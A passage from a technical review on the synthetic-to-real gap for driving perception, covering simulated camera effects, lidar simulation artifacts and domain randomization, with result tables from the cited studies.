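| KITTI (real), 2,975 | 79.12 | 81.89 | 2.77 |

For both renderers, training on 2,975 images with camera effects worked better than training on 21,000 without them, as one would expect if the missing effects matter.

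In the last two rows, adding blur and noise to real photographs, which already have both, still helped by two to three points. Some of the benefit for rendered images must therefore come from extra variety in general. Some may also come from longer training, since the altered copies doubled the number of images while the number of passes through the data stayed the same. That leaves perhaps two to five points for the missing camera effects themselves.

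Without the camera effects, detectors trained on Virtual KITTI scored 24.5 points lower than detectors trained on the same number of real KITTI images. Adding the effects closed about 30% of that gap. For Grand Theft Auto V, the gap was 32.3 points and the effects closed about 14% of it. Both percentages may be a little high, because Carlson and colleagues tried several ranges for the effects and kept those that gave the best detectors.

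They also trained detectors with one effect at a time, on 2,975 images. The table gives the gain in points over unaltered images.

| Effect | Virtual KITTI | Grand Theft Auto V | Cityscapes (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour fringing | 6.48 | 2.09 | 0.56 |
| Blur | 5.12 | 2.34 | −0.59 |
| Exposure | 2.77 | 1.12 | −0.41 |
| Sensor noise | 4.00 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| Colour shift | 3.99 | 1.78 | 1.45 |
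| All five | 7.28 | 4.41 | 2.24 |

Blur and noise improved the detectors trained on rendered images but not the one trained on Cityscapes photographs. This is the study's best evidence that the rendered images lacked something specific. Shifting the colours did help the Cityscapes detector, because Cityscapes photographs have a different colour cast from those in KITTI.

The separate gains for Virtual KITTI add up to 22.4 points, but all five effects together gave only 7.28, so their benefits largely overlap. Fringing, blur and noise may all disturb the overly clean edges and surfaces that a detector would otherwise learn. If so, the exact physics of each effect matters less than it might seem, and PASTA's spectrum jitter may work partly for the same reason.

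Carlson and colleagues argue that physical accuracy matters. On the full Virtual KITTI set, Gaussian noise of uniform strength lowered the score by 1.27 points, while their chain of five effects raised it by 4.27. But the chain's other effects could account for that difference, and on the game images uniform noise raised the score by 2.21 points. A fair test would compare uniform noise with the chain's noise alone, on the same images.

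Because the treatment covers whole frames, the gains are not evidence of a shortcut. In the example images that Carlson and colleagues inspected, the improved detectors more often found small, distant cars and cars in overexposed areas, where camera effects remove the largest share of the detail.

### Fitting the simulation to one sensor

Effects of random strength prepare a detector for many cameras, but a car maker knows which camera its cars will have and can fit the strengths to it. Rozantsev and colleagues found that fitted strengths worked better than random ones for all three of their detectors. The part model scored 0.93 with fitted strengths and 0.82 with random ones drawn from the same range. The network gained only 0.02 from fitting.

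The usual noise model may be too simple. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes real sensor noise as often non-Gaussian and correlated over time, and as dependent on temperature, motion, light and the surfaces in view. A simulator that draws independent noise for every frame reproduces none of these properties.

*Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* (2025) presents a way to measure the noise of a particular camera, partly from dark frames, which are exposures without light. The researchers calibrated four sensors, from a professional camera to smartphones, and judged their synthetic noise by comparing a denoising network's performance on it with the network's performance on real noise. The gap in performance was 54–64% smaller than with manufacturers' noise profiles. The researchers attribute the profiles' failure to smartphone software, which reduces noise even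 in supposedly raw files.

Simulated noise must also be added at the right stage of image processing. In a camera, noise arises before colour reconstruction and contrast adjustment, which spread and amplify it. The simulator in *Hybrid Event Frame Sensors* (2025) therefore converts a finished picture back to an estimate of the raw sensor signal, adds calibrated noise to that signal and processes it into a picture again.

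The source picture limits how accurate this conversion can be. *VisionSIM* (2026) compares its simulator's sensor models with real measurements. For a single-photon sensor, the detection statistic was 0.221 in simulation and 0.229 in measurement. The simulation started from ordinary video, and the researchers attribute the limit on its accuracy to the camera's unknown white balance and brightness response. A renderer avoids this problem if it supplies the light values directly.

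The cowpea study *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* tested this difference on detectors. The researchers rendered each plant scene both as a normal 8-bit image, with 256 brightness levels per colour, and as unprocessed light values. They searched for the best-matching settings for exposure, white balance, noise, blur, sharpening, lens shading and JPEG compression. They measured the match with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest shift in values needed to turn one set into the other.

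The search reduced the distance by about a quarter for both kinds of image, with the largest improvement coming from simulating compression. But detection improved only for the unprocessed light values. When the detector had seen no real photographs of the crop, its average score on real photographs rose from 12.2 mAP@0.5 with hand-chosen settings to 15.3 with fitted ones. For the 8-bit images, the score went from 9.4 to 9.2. The researchers attribute this to detail already lost in the brightest and darkest areas of an 8-bit render, which a better camera model can do little to improve. If they are right, developers should add camera effects before the game engine saves a finished picture.

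All of these scores are low. A detector trained on real photographs from another location reached about 50, so fitting the camera closed only a small part of the gap between rendered and real plants.

*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) concludes that the output of CARLA's simulated event camera can't replace real recordings for training traffic detectors. It lists the lack of realistic noise and the overly regular timing of the events among the likely reasons.

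### Penalizing sensitivity outside the object

A different remedy leaves the images alone and changes the training objective. Nagano and colleagues do this with their penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the target object. They call it the provenance loss and add it to the usual training loss:

L = L_cls + α · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, and f(x) is the model's score for the correct class of image x. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel. The mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

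In an image of four pixels, the first two belong to the object and the gradient is 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mask deletes the first two values, so the penalty is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Training can reduce the penalty by making the score less sensitive to the last two pixels. If an image combines parts of two labelled pictures, the loss penalizes the sensitivity of each class's score to the pixels from the other picture.

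Nagano and colleagues located birds with models trained only on image-level class names, located human actions from skeleton movements, and classified images of birds and wild animals. None of these tests used a driving detector or box labels in training. The gains were mostly small; for example, AP rose from 38.0 to 39.7 for the actions, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.0% on 200 bird species.

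The exception was Waterbirds, a dataset built so that the background strongly predicts whether a bird lives on land or water. Accuracy there rose from 71.4% to 80.7%. The penalty should remove this kind of shortcut because the misleading cue lies entirely outside the object.

A control with the first bird task supports the explanation. The score was 62.3 without any penalty and rose to 65.1 with the correct mask, but fell to 60.5 with a mask of random pixels and to 61.1 with a penalty on the whole image. The mask doesn't have to be perfect, since enlarging or shrinking the object region by up to 30% lowered the classification score by less than one point.

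The penalty can't remove a mark on the object itself, because the mask multiplies the gradient there by zero, however large α is.

Borders are a more complicated case because they lie on both sides of the mask. If a detector measures the jump between the last pixel of the car and the first pixel of the road, the loss penalizes its dependence on the road pixel. The detector can avoid the penalty by comparing the last two pixels of the car instead. The outermost car pixel contains some light from the road in a photograph but not in a pasted car, so the cue is still available inside the mask.

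The penalty may also discourage a detector from comparing a car with its surroundings, which it has to do to find exactly where the car ends. In the bird task, one model's score at a strict overlap of 0.7 fell from 28.6 to 23.1, although its scores at 0.3 and 0.5 rose. Other models improved at 0.7, so the drop is only a warning sign, but box accuracy would be the first thing to check in a driving detector. Mixed blending and unlabelled distractors don't have this problem, and they also work on marks inside the object.

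## Simulated lidar that is too clean

A lidar emits laser pulses and calculates the distance to objects from the time the reflected light takes to return. The Velodyne HDL-64E, the lidar used for KITTI, has 64 lasers on a rotating base and collects about 110,000 points per turn (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *LiDARsim*). Detectors for this sensor draw 3D boxes around objects in the resulting point cloud.

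A simulator makes a point cloud by ray casting. For each laser and each angle, it follows a straight line from the virtual sensor into the scene and places a point where the line first meets a surface. Grand Theft Auto V also returns the class and identity of each object hit, according to *A LiDAR Point Cloud Generator* (2018), so every point comes with a label.

### What the simulated scan lacks

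Ray casting gives a point for every ray that meets a surface. A real pulse can come back too weak to register, for example from a dark, distant or steeply inclined surface, and most pulses pass through window glass. Manivasagam and colleagues found that real scans had about 10% fewer points than ray-cast versions, and that some vehicles had many more points in simulation than in reality. CARLA can delete points, but according to *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022), it picks them at random, regardless of the material.

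Simulated distances are also exact unless a developer adds noise, and CARLA's source reference lists a default noise level of zero. The real Velodyne is accurate to about 2 centimetres.

The scan pattern is also too regular. CARLA's *Cameras and sensors* describes lasers spread over the vertical field of view, with one ray cast per point. The real Velodyne has two units with different optical centres and fields of view. It also takes a tenth of a second per turn at its usual speed. A car driving at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in that time, which slightly distorts the scan.

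Real lidars report the intensity, or strength, of each return, which depends partly on the material that reflected it. Grand Theft Auto V stores no reflectivity, and IAMAI Simulations' *Lidar sensor*, the documentation for the simulator Project AirSim, says intensity is "currently not simulated". In *SqueezeSeg*, Wu, Wan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to label every lidar point in real KITTI scans, and its IoU for cars fell from 64.6 to 57.1 without intensity.

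Finally, ray casting usually hits a crude, invisible copy of each object instead of the detailed body that the player sees. Game engines keep this copy, called a collision mesh, to speed up physics calculations.

Simulators have improved on some of these points. *NIDAR* (2026) reports that engine-based simulators partly model noise and lost returns, but that a notable gap to real data remains.

### Pedestrians as cylinders

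*SqueezeSeg* first reported that Grand Theft Auto V "often" reduces pedestrians to cylinders, and Wu and colleagues therefore used their game data only for cars. Hurl, Czarnecki and Waslander (2019), in *Precise Synthetic Image and LiDAR (PreSIL) Dataset for Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, repeat the statement and support it by showing collision meshes next to the figures the game draws, with point clouds of the same pedestrians made from each. They also show vehicles beyond about 30 metres that the game's ray casting missed entirely.

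The report's claim, with the qualifier "often", is correct for the game's ray-casting function but doesn't apply to its graphics. Hurl and colleagues avoided the problem by reading distances from the depth buffer, a hidden image that records how far away each pixel is and includes people's arms and legs.

Simulating a person as a cylinder matters more at close range. Hurl and colleagues spaced their simulated rays 0.09 degrees apart horizontally and 0.42 degrees vertically, to match the Velodyne. At 25 metres, the points are about 4 centimetres apart horizontally and 18 centimetres vertically, so a person half a metre wide and 1.75 metres tall gets about 120 of them, enough to separate the legs. At 75 metres the same person gets about 13, and a cylinder would look much the same.

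Even with accurate pedestrian bodies, a detector trained on 40,000 of the improved game frames scored 11.85 AP for pedestrians on KITTI at Moderate difficulty, against 51.31 for one trained on real frames. The detector also used camera images, which may account for some of the loss. Hurl and colleagues didn't train a detector on the cylinders, so their results don't show how much the cylinders would have lowered the score.

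### The same race, recorded and simulated

In most comparisons of real and simulated lidar, the scans differ in content as well as in the sensor. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the difference in content in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* by replaying real drives in a simulator. The drives were recorded at an autonomous racing competition in Las Vegas, where every car logged its position by GPS. The researchers moved 3D models of the cars along the recorded paths on a model of the track and simulated the lidar. This gave 6,000 pairs of real and simulated scans, in which the race car is the only object class.

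They trained two detectors on each version: PointRCNN, which works on individual points, and PointPillars, which first groups points into vertical columns. Neither used intensity. The scores are AP on real scans at an overlap of 0.7, averaged over five training runs. The last two rows are for variants of the simulated data made to test suspected causes.

| Training data | PointRCNN | PointPillars |
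|---|---|---|
| Real | 51.96 | 41.10 |
| Simulated | 38.23 | 13.36 |
| Simulated, with 2 cm of range noise | 41.61 | 18.77 |
| Simulated, with 20% of points removed | 37.57 | 14.05 |

Huch and colleagues put the gap at around 14 points for PointRCNN and about 28 for PointPillars, so the choice of detector matters as much as the simulator.

The gap also varied with distance. PointRCNN had a gap up to 33 metres and from 67 to 100 metres, but almost none in between. The detector trained on real scans also did poorly at long range, scoring 16.31 compared with 90.41 at close range.

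Huch and colleagues overlaid the points that fell on the cars in many scans, and they attribute the gap partly to noise and lost returns. Real cars had 219 points on average, and simulated cars had 251. The wheels had few points in the real scans, probably because tyres are dark and parts of them are steeply inclined to the beam. At long range the real points were so scattered that the shape of a car was barely recognizable, while the simulated cars kept their shape.

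The noise experiment supports the first part of this explanation. Adding noise closed about a quarter of the gap for PointRCNN and a fifth for PointPillars. Removing lidar returns changed the scores by less than one point. Huch and colleagues then removed more returns at long range, to match the real distribution, and got almost the same result. They conclude that other effects contribute, and suggest that a more physical model of lost returns might do better than random deletion.

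Label errors are another possible cause. The real boxes come from GPS positions that were not synchronized with the lidar, and in one frame the box is off by about 0.8 metres. For a car 4.88 metres long, that shift alone lowers the overlap to 0.72, barely above the threshold. But at an overlap of 0.5, where such errors matter less, the gap grows to 18 points for PointRCNN and 39 for PointPillars, so misplaced boxes can't be the main explanation. The simulated track also lacked some objects beyond the wall, so a little of the content gap remained.

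### Changing the virtual sensor in CARLA

Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Synth It Like KITTI*, tested lidar faults on ordinary traffic. They generated about 15,000 frames in CARLA with a sensor setup modeled on KITTI's, and used roughly half for training. They varied the traffic and the sensor's tilt, and changed the virtual lidar and the bounding boxes in several ways. They trained a Voxel R-CNN, a detector that divides space into small cells, on each version.

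CARLA's standard lidar stops at glass, and the collision mesh of a moving vehicle has a single material, which makes its windows indistinguishable from its doors. In one change, Marcus and colleagues built new meshes that preserve the materials and let the ray continue through glass.

CARLA's boxes enclose the whole vehicle, whereas human labellers see only part of it and may draw the box tighter. Marcus and colleagues also shortened each box, by more when the lidar points covered less of the vehicle.

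The table gives AP for cars on KITTI at Moderate difficulty and an overlap of 0.7. All rows after the first use the smaller boxes, and the last three synthetic rows each add one effect to the version with two optical centres.

| Version of the synthetic data | Synthetic data only | Fine-tuned on about 400 real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Original boxes, transparent windows | 37.27 | 81.52 |
| Solid windows | 53.95 | 80.11 |
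| Transparent windows | 62.77 | 81.39 |
| Points taken from a depth camera | 61.77 | 80.45 |
| Transparent windows, two optical centres | 64.29 | 81.64 |
| … with noise | 64.22 | 80.15 |
| … with lost returns | 62.77 | 80.51 |
| … with simulated intensity | 55.53 | 80.09 |
| Real KITTI data only | 82.9 | – |

The largest difference, 25.5 points, came from the training boxes, not the sensor. Both detectors found about the same cars, since they scored 80.8 and 80.7 for flat boxes in the camera image, but the one trained on the original boxes drew its 3D boxes too large.

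Among the sensor properties, transparent windows helped most, with a gain of 8.8 points. Two optical centres added 1.5. Noise made no difference, lost returns lowered the result by 1.5 points, and simulated intensity lowered it by 8.8. Marcus and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning on about 400 real frames brought every version to between 80.1 and 81.6, just below the 82.9 from training on the full real set. The differences between sensors and the penalty for oversized boxes nearly vanished. Marcus and colleagues give no score for a detector trained on those 400 frames alone, so the contribution of the synthetic data is unknown. Fine-tuning on the full real set gave 82.6 to 83.3, at best a marginal improvement over 82.9.

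### Whether noise and dropped points close the gap

Adding noise to simulated lidar mostly fails to close the sim-to-real gap for detectors. It closed at most a quarter of the gap in the racing study and none of it in the CARLA study. Marcus and colleagues suspect that Voxel R-CNN ignores small shifts because it pools the points in each cell. They may be right, but PointPillars also pools points, and noise raised its score by 5.4 points.

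Dropping points helped neither study's detectors. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* gives a possible reason. After the researchers thinned their simulated roadside scans to the density of the real ones, the simulated cars had only about half as many points as real cars at the same distance, so deleting more would not help. Rebuilding the cars at real size and density raised validation AP from about 0.56 to 0.63.

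Lost returns can matter greatly for another kind of network, which arranges the scan as an image where each lost return is an empty pixel. *DRUM* (Miyawaki, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of deleting points from Grand Theft Auto V scans before training one such network, SqueezeSegV2, which labels every point and uses images of 64 by 512 pixels. Trained on scans without lost returns, it scored 1.1 IoU for cars on KITTI. Random deletion at the average real rate raised this to 55.2, and the best learned pattern of deletion raised it to 67.3.

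About four fifths of that improvement came from having gaps, regardless of where they were. A network trained without empty pixels probably handles them badly, whereas for a detector that takes a list of points as input, a lost return only shortens the list. In a second experiment with 19 classes, Miyawaki and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on real scans to imitate lost returns. The car score rose from 6 to more than 56 for a network that processes scans as images, compared with a rise from about 56 to at least 73 for one that divides space into cells.

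The source of the simulated intensity values also matters. In *SqueezeSegV2*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a network on unlabelled real scans to predict intensity from point positions, then used it to fill in the missing values in game data. Their car IoU rose from 30.0 to 42.0. Marcus and colleagues wrote their intensity formula by hand, and it made results worse.

### How lidar artifacts compare with image artifacts

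Missing range noise and an ideal scan pattern affect the whole scan, much as missing sensor noise and lens blur affect a whole rendered photograph, so a detector can't use them to locate cars.

Simulated car models with solid windows lack the holes that glass leaves in real lidar point clouds. Those holes are a valid cue for detecting cars, but a detector trained on these models can't learn it. A detector trained on real KITTI scans scored 62.67 on simulated cars with solid windows and 68.34 on simulated cars with transparent ones.

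Cylindrical pedestrians could become a true shortcut, since in the game mostly people have that shape and no real pedestrian does. The closest equivalent in images is a crude 3D model, but a lidar simulator can give the wrong shape to a pedestrian that looks perfect on screen.

Simulated intensity gives the strongest hint of a shortcut. It raised the score on CARLA validation scans from 89.61 to 89.88 but lowered it on KITTI. Marcus and colleagues infer that the network learned a pattern in the simulated values that real data doesn't have. They did not test whether the detector relies on such a pattern, and intensities that are wrong everywhere could also lower the KITTI score.

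## Domain randomization

In the two-cue example, the classifier stopped relying on sharp borders once they were as common on background as on cars. Domain randomization applies the same fix to every scene setting a developer can control, by drawing new values for each image regardless of where the cars are.

Partial randomization would be enough for an ideal classifier. If the developer randomizes the border in a share q of the regions and leaves the rest as the renderer made them, the border is right with probability

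p = 0.99 · (1 − q) + 0.5 · q

The artifact cue's accuracy falls below the shape cue's 90% once q, the fraction of images randomized, exceeds 0.09/0.49, or about 18%. Developers usually randomize every image anyway, which is prudent because a neural network may need a larger reduction in the artifact cue's accuracy than an ideal classifier would before it stops relying on the artifact.

The method comes from robotics. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a network that learned in simulation to locate simple objects on a table. The researchers gave the objects, the table, the floor and the robot random plain colours, gradients or checker patterns, so that the network could recognise objects only by their size and shape. They also varied the lights, the camera, the clutter on the table and the image noise, but kept the table at a fixed height because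 they had only one uncalibrated camera from which to work out positions.

Domain-randomized images don't have to look real. If they vary widely enough, a real photograph should fall within the range that the network has trained on.

### Random cars on random photographs

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues at NVIDIA (2018) applied domain randomization to car detection. Their generator places up to 14 cars, drawn from 36 downloaded 3D models of ordinary sedans and hatchbacks, at random positions and angles. It covers each car with a random photograph from Flickr 8K, a collection of about 8,000 everyday pictures. It then adds "flying distractors" such as cones, spheres, arrows, trees and pedestrians, also with random textures, which the detector has to ignore.

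The generator lights the scene with a weak ambient light and 1 to 12 point lights in random places. The camera can view the scene from any side, at 5 to 30 degrees above the horizontal, and can tilt or roll by up to 30 degrees. Finally, the generator pastes the result over another random photograph. It produces 30 labelled images per second, so 100,000 images take less than an hour.

Tremblay and colleagues added the distractors to teach the network to ignore nearby patterns and detect partly hidden cars. The distractors probably also weaken the pasted-border shortcut, as the unlabelled products did in Dwibedi and colleagues' kitchen experiment.

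They trained three detectors on 100,000 of these images and, separately, on 2,500 images from Virtual KITTI. They tested the detectors on 500 real KITTI images, counting only the "Easy" cars. The scores are AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Randomized images | Virtual KITTI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 | +10.2 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 | +6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 | −1.6 |

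Two of the three detectors scored 7 and 10 points higher when trained on the randomized images than on the other training set, and the strongest scored slightly lower. This is a good result for images that look nothing like a street, especially since the other set imitates the test data.

However, Tremblay and colleagues stopped training when the score on the test images levelled off, and reported only the best results. Using the test set to choose the models inflates all six scores. They also report no repeated runs, so the 1.6-point difference for Faster R-CNN could easily be chance. The randomized set was also 40 times larger, though with pretrained weights their detector stopped improving after about 10,000 images.

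The Faster R-CNN trained on randomized images was more precise than the comparison model at most recall levels, but less precise at the highest ones. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that the generator left out patterns found on real streets, such as rows of parked cars.

They also tested the advice of Lepetit's group to freeze the pretrained backbone when training on synthetic images. Freezing lowered the Faster R-CNN score from 78.1 to 66.4. Lepetit and colleagues used less varied renders, so the two results may not conflict. Highly varied training images reduce the need to protect the backbone, and freezing it also prevents useful learning.

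### Which random settings matter

Tremblay and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time, using a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone and 50,000 images.

| Change to the full recipe | AP | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | – |
| One fixed light | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| No random textures on the cars | 69.0 | 4.7 |
| 4,000 textures instead of 8,000 | 71.5 | 2.2 |
| No augmentation (crops, flips, noise, brightness and so on) | 72.0 | 1.7 |
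| Random lights, but no brightness or contrast changes | 73.6 | 0.1 |

Leaving out the distractors lowered the score by about 1%. Randomizing the lights mattered most, and once they varied, changing the brightness and contrast of the finished image added almost nothing. Moving a light shifts the highlights and shadows on a car's body, which is a much more complex change than brightening the whole image.

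The ablation does not show whether the lost points came from shortcuts. Fixing the light may make the shading on a car a reliable cue only during training, but it also gives the detector no practice with other lighting. The experiment again used test-set performance to decide when to stop training, so the smallest differences in the table are probably noise.

*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) also reports that lighting matters, in this case for a humanoid robot that learns in simulation to open doors by camera. Without any visual randomization, the robot succeeded in only 5–20% of attempts. Its success rate fell by 15–30% when the lighting was fixed, but by only 4–8% when a tenth of the available textures were used. These figures don't carry over to detectors, because opening doors is a control task that involves no bounding boxes, but they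 suggest that developers need random lighting more than a very large texture library.

### Keeping the structure of the street

The same NVIDIA group then changed what it randomized. In structured domain randomization, Prakash and colleagues still draw most settings at random, but they put objects only where a street would have them. The program works in a fixed order, which they write as a product of probabilities:

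p(s) · p(g | s) · ∏ p(cᵢ | g) · ∏ p(oⱼ | cᵢ) · p(I | s, g, c, o)

Structured domain randomization first picks a scenario s from about 20 options, such as a rural two-lane road or an urban six-lane road with a grassy median. The scenario determines the range of the global settings g, which include the curve of the road, the position of the sun, the clouds and the camera angle. From these settings, the program generates parallel strips cᵢ, one for each lane, pavement and verge, with random colours, cracks and oil stains. It then places each object oⱼ on a suitable strip, so vehicles go in lanes, pedestrians and cyclists on pavements, and houses beside the road, and renders the image I. In plain domain randomization, an object's position doesn't depend on any strip.

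Prakash and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on several synthetic datasets, tested it on all 7,500 labelled KITTI images, and measured AP for cars at an overlap of 0.7.

| Training data | Images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, direct copies only | 2,200 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 33.6 |
| Virtual KITTI, full set | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim200k | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
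| Plain randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Structured randomization scored highest at every difficulty level, and on Hard it more than doubled the score of plain randomization. It also beat a detector trained on real images from BDD100K. Plain randomization scored lower even with 100 times as many images. On a smaller KITTI test set, training on 100,000 plain images gave 25.6 on Hard, compared with 43.7 for 1,000 structured images.

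Structured randomization's score of 77.3 on Easy is doubtful. It got 69.6 on the smaller test set, although its Moderate and Hard scores and all three scores for plain randomization were nearly the same on both sets. Prakash and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 69.6 is more accurate, structured randomization has no clear lead over Virtual KITTI or Sim200k on large, fully visible cars, though it still leads on Moderate and Hard.

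### What randomizing everything destroys

The two-cue calculation also shows why plain randomization does worst on hard cases. The cues are now shape and context. Context is whether an object sits on a road and has a plausible size for its distance. Suppose context is right 85% of the time, so its weight is ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. Unlike the sharp border, context is as reliable on real roads as in a well-built simulation.

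For a large, near car, shape might give the right answer 95% of the time and have a weight of 2.94. Shape then determines every answer, so accuracy is 95% with or without context. For a half-hidden car 25 pixels tall, shape might give the right answer only 70% of the time and have a weight of 0.85. Context then determines every answer, and accuracy is 85%. If the developer places the cars at random, context predicts nothing in training and its weight drops to zero, so accuracy for the small car falls to 70%.

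Plain randomization reached 73% of the score of structured randomization on Easy, 59% on Moderate and 46% on Hard. Randomizing a setting removes any link between it and the label, including links that hold in the real world, so a developer has to decide which links to keep.

But context can't be the whole explanation, because plain randomization also did much worse on large cars, for which context makes no difference in the calculation. The training sets also differed in that cars in the structured images came in nine standard paint colours with plausible gloss, while those in the plain images were covered in photographs.

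Prakash and colleagues' ablation of the structured recipe supports this caution. The score fell when they replaced the 3D surroundings with random flat photographs, but it fell most when they stopped varying colour saturation. Varying the light mattered less than in the earlier study. They compared random light with broad daylight, and KITTI contains only daytime images in fair weather, so the test could hardly show a benefit for night driving. Limiting the scenes to one type gave scores of 46.0 for rural, 47.7 for suburban and 51.9 for urban roads, compared with 52.5 for the full mixture.

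Context that is too regular can also hurt a detector. When Prakash and colleagues kept every vehicle aligned within a lane, the detector got worse at finding parked cars and cars on side streets. A detector trained on scenes that never show a pedestrian in the road could miss one there, so some objects should appear in unlikely places.

### Variety against realism

Researchers often use these experiments to argue that varied training images are better than realistic ones. Vanherle and colleagues conclude from Tremblay and colleagues' result that randomization can substitute for realism. In their review, Hofmeijer and colleagues write that variety often helps more than visual realism, citing Tremblay and colleagues and a study on industrial parts.

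The evidence for driving is weaker than the claim suggests. Tremblay and colleagues used 2,500 images from Virtual KITTI and evaluated only on easy cars. Prakash and colleagues used all of Virtual KITTI, which repeats its scenes with different weather, lighting and camera directions. The full dataset beat plain randomization by 14 to 16 points at every difficulty level, so adding variety to a realistic dataset worked better than giving up realism.

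Structured randomization doesn't settle the dispute either, because its images are both more varied than Virtual KITTI's and more realistic than the plain randomized ones. The results do show that a scene's layout can matter more than its rendering quality. The Sim200k images, taken from Grand Theft Auto V, look better than the structured randomized ones, but training on eight times as many of them gave worse results. Prakash and colleagues think this is because the game's roads, buildings and trees never move. Experiments that change only the rendering quality provide stronger evidence for realism.

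Results from a learned renderer also suggest that layout matters more than the look of individual objects. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) tested three sets of 3D models for the vehicles and other objects inserted into generated driving scenes. AP changed by at most 0.007 for any of the ten classes, and the researchers concluded that the look of the models hardly matters if the layout stays the same. Each set had only one model per class, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether many models would be better than one.

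### Newer ablations on other tasks

The most careful recent ablation is in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, where Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained the detector YOLO11 on 4,000 path-traced images of 32 factory parts, such as washers, screws and pneumatic fittings, and tested it on 508 real photographs. They trained every version six times and report the average.

The largest single gain came from simulating physics, so that parts drop and settle instead of floating at random angles. Removing physics from the full recipe also caused the largest loss. Random light colours helped less, and matching the camera's lens settings added a little more. As with the structured street, it helped to restrict random placement to arrangements that could occur.

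For surfaces, random was better than realistic. The scores below are mAP@0.5 on the real photographs.

| Shape of the part | Surface | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 3D model | Random materials | 95.1 |
| Exact 3D model | Materials matched by hand | 92.5 |
| Scan of the real part | Random materials | 92.8 |
| Scan of the real part | Scanned surface | 86.6 |

Araya-Martinez and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to shadows and light from the scanning session, which the scan records as part of the surface. Sudhakar and colleagues had seen the same kind of damage when they baked the wrong lighting into household objects. Random materials remove that false cue, so the detector has to use shape.

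The two exact-model versions both scored 99.3 on held-out synthetic images but differed by 2.6 points on real ones. As with the roadside detector in the textbook story, testing on images from the same renderer did not show which detector was better.

The finding about placement probably carries over to driving, because Prakash and colleagues found something similar on streets. The finding about surfaces is less certain to transfer. A washer has one fixed shape, so a detector loses little if it ignores the surface. Pedestrians change shape with every step, and at a distance a detector may need colour and brightness to separate a person from a wall. The effect of backgrounds also differed. A realistic scan of the room gave 92.1, no better than the 92.5 with random backgrounds, whereas random backgrounds made the car detector worse. A road is good evidence that cars are present, while a detector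 can infer little from a table about which screw lies on it.

Rüter (2026), in *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, a doctoral thesis at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports results from over 1,700 trained models. Much of the work compares 25 ways of altering finished images during training, such as blur, noise and colour changes. Rüter did not randomize the 3D scenes in this comparison, so it tests image augmentation, a related technique that takes less effort than domain randomization. Two of the three tasks come from aviation. One is detecting the basket at the end of a refuelling hose, and the other is labelling every pixel in drone images of a village. The third task is driving, with models trained on Virtual KITTI 2 and tested on KITTI, but it also uses pixel labels instead of boxes.

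On the driving task, random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue raised the median score of five networks by a relative 6.0%, which would take a network from 54.3 mIoU to about 57.6. The score for vehicles rose 9.2 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 23.8 across networks. Only this colour jitter and a random shift of the colour channels improved the median on all three tasks. Blur helped on two of them and mostly hurt on the drone images. Rüter notes that the colour changes sometimes made the images less like real ones, and suggests that they work as randomization.

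Applying all 25 alterations, each with a probability of 50%, lowered the median on the driving task by 17.1%. People on the street are barely visible in some of the resulting images, and random variation helps only while the object remains recognizable.

These gains probably overstate what a driving developer would get today, since standard detector training already includes colour jitter. Rüter also kept the best of three training runs for each version, which makes small differences unreliable. But scene randomization may be more effective than these results indicate. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) reports that randomizing the 3D scene was far more effective for a robot's camera than altering the 2D images.

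### What randomization cannot remove

Domain randomization can vary only what the program controls. *Adversarial Domain Randomization* (2018) points out that the method assumes the simulator already has objects of the right shapes, sizes and types. If all 36 car models have crude wheels, randomizing textures and lighting won't correct them, and a generator with only sedans and hatchbacks won't produce a lorry.

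Randomizing the scene doesn't change how the engine smooths edges, filters textures or approximates reflected light, and it doesn't add the lens blur and sensor noise that the engine leaves out. When the whole street is rendered, these artifacts affect objects and background alike, so the detector can't use them as a shortcut, but they still leave it unprepared for real photographs.

Such marks could also become a shortcut in Tremblay and colleagues' composites. Suppose an image has 1,000 regions, of which 100 are rendered cars, 100 are rendered distractors and 800 are background photograph. If every rendered object has the engine's mark, half of the marked regions are cars, so the mark alone is weak evidence for a car. But none of the 800 unmarked regions contains a labelled car. A detector can therefore learn that anything without the mark is background, and nothing on a real road has the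 mark. Randomizing textures and lights or adding more distractors doesn't break this link. Background photographs that show real cars may strengthen it, because those cars have no boxes and so count as background. Tremblay and colleagues describe no step to remove such photographs.

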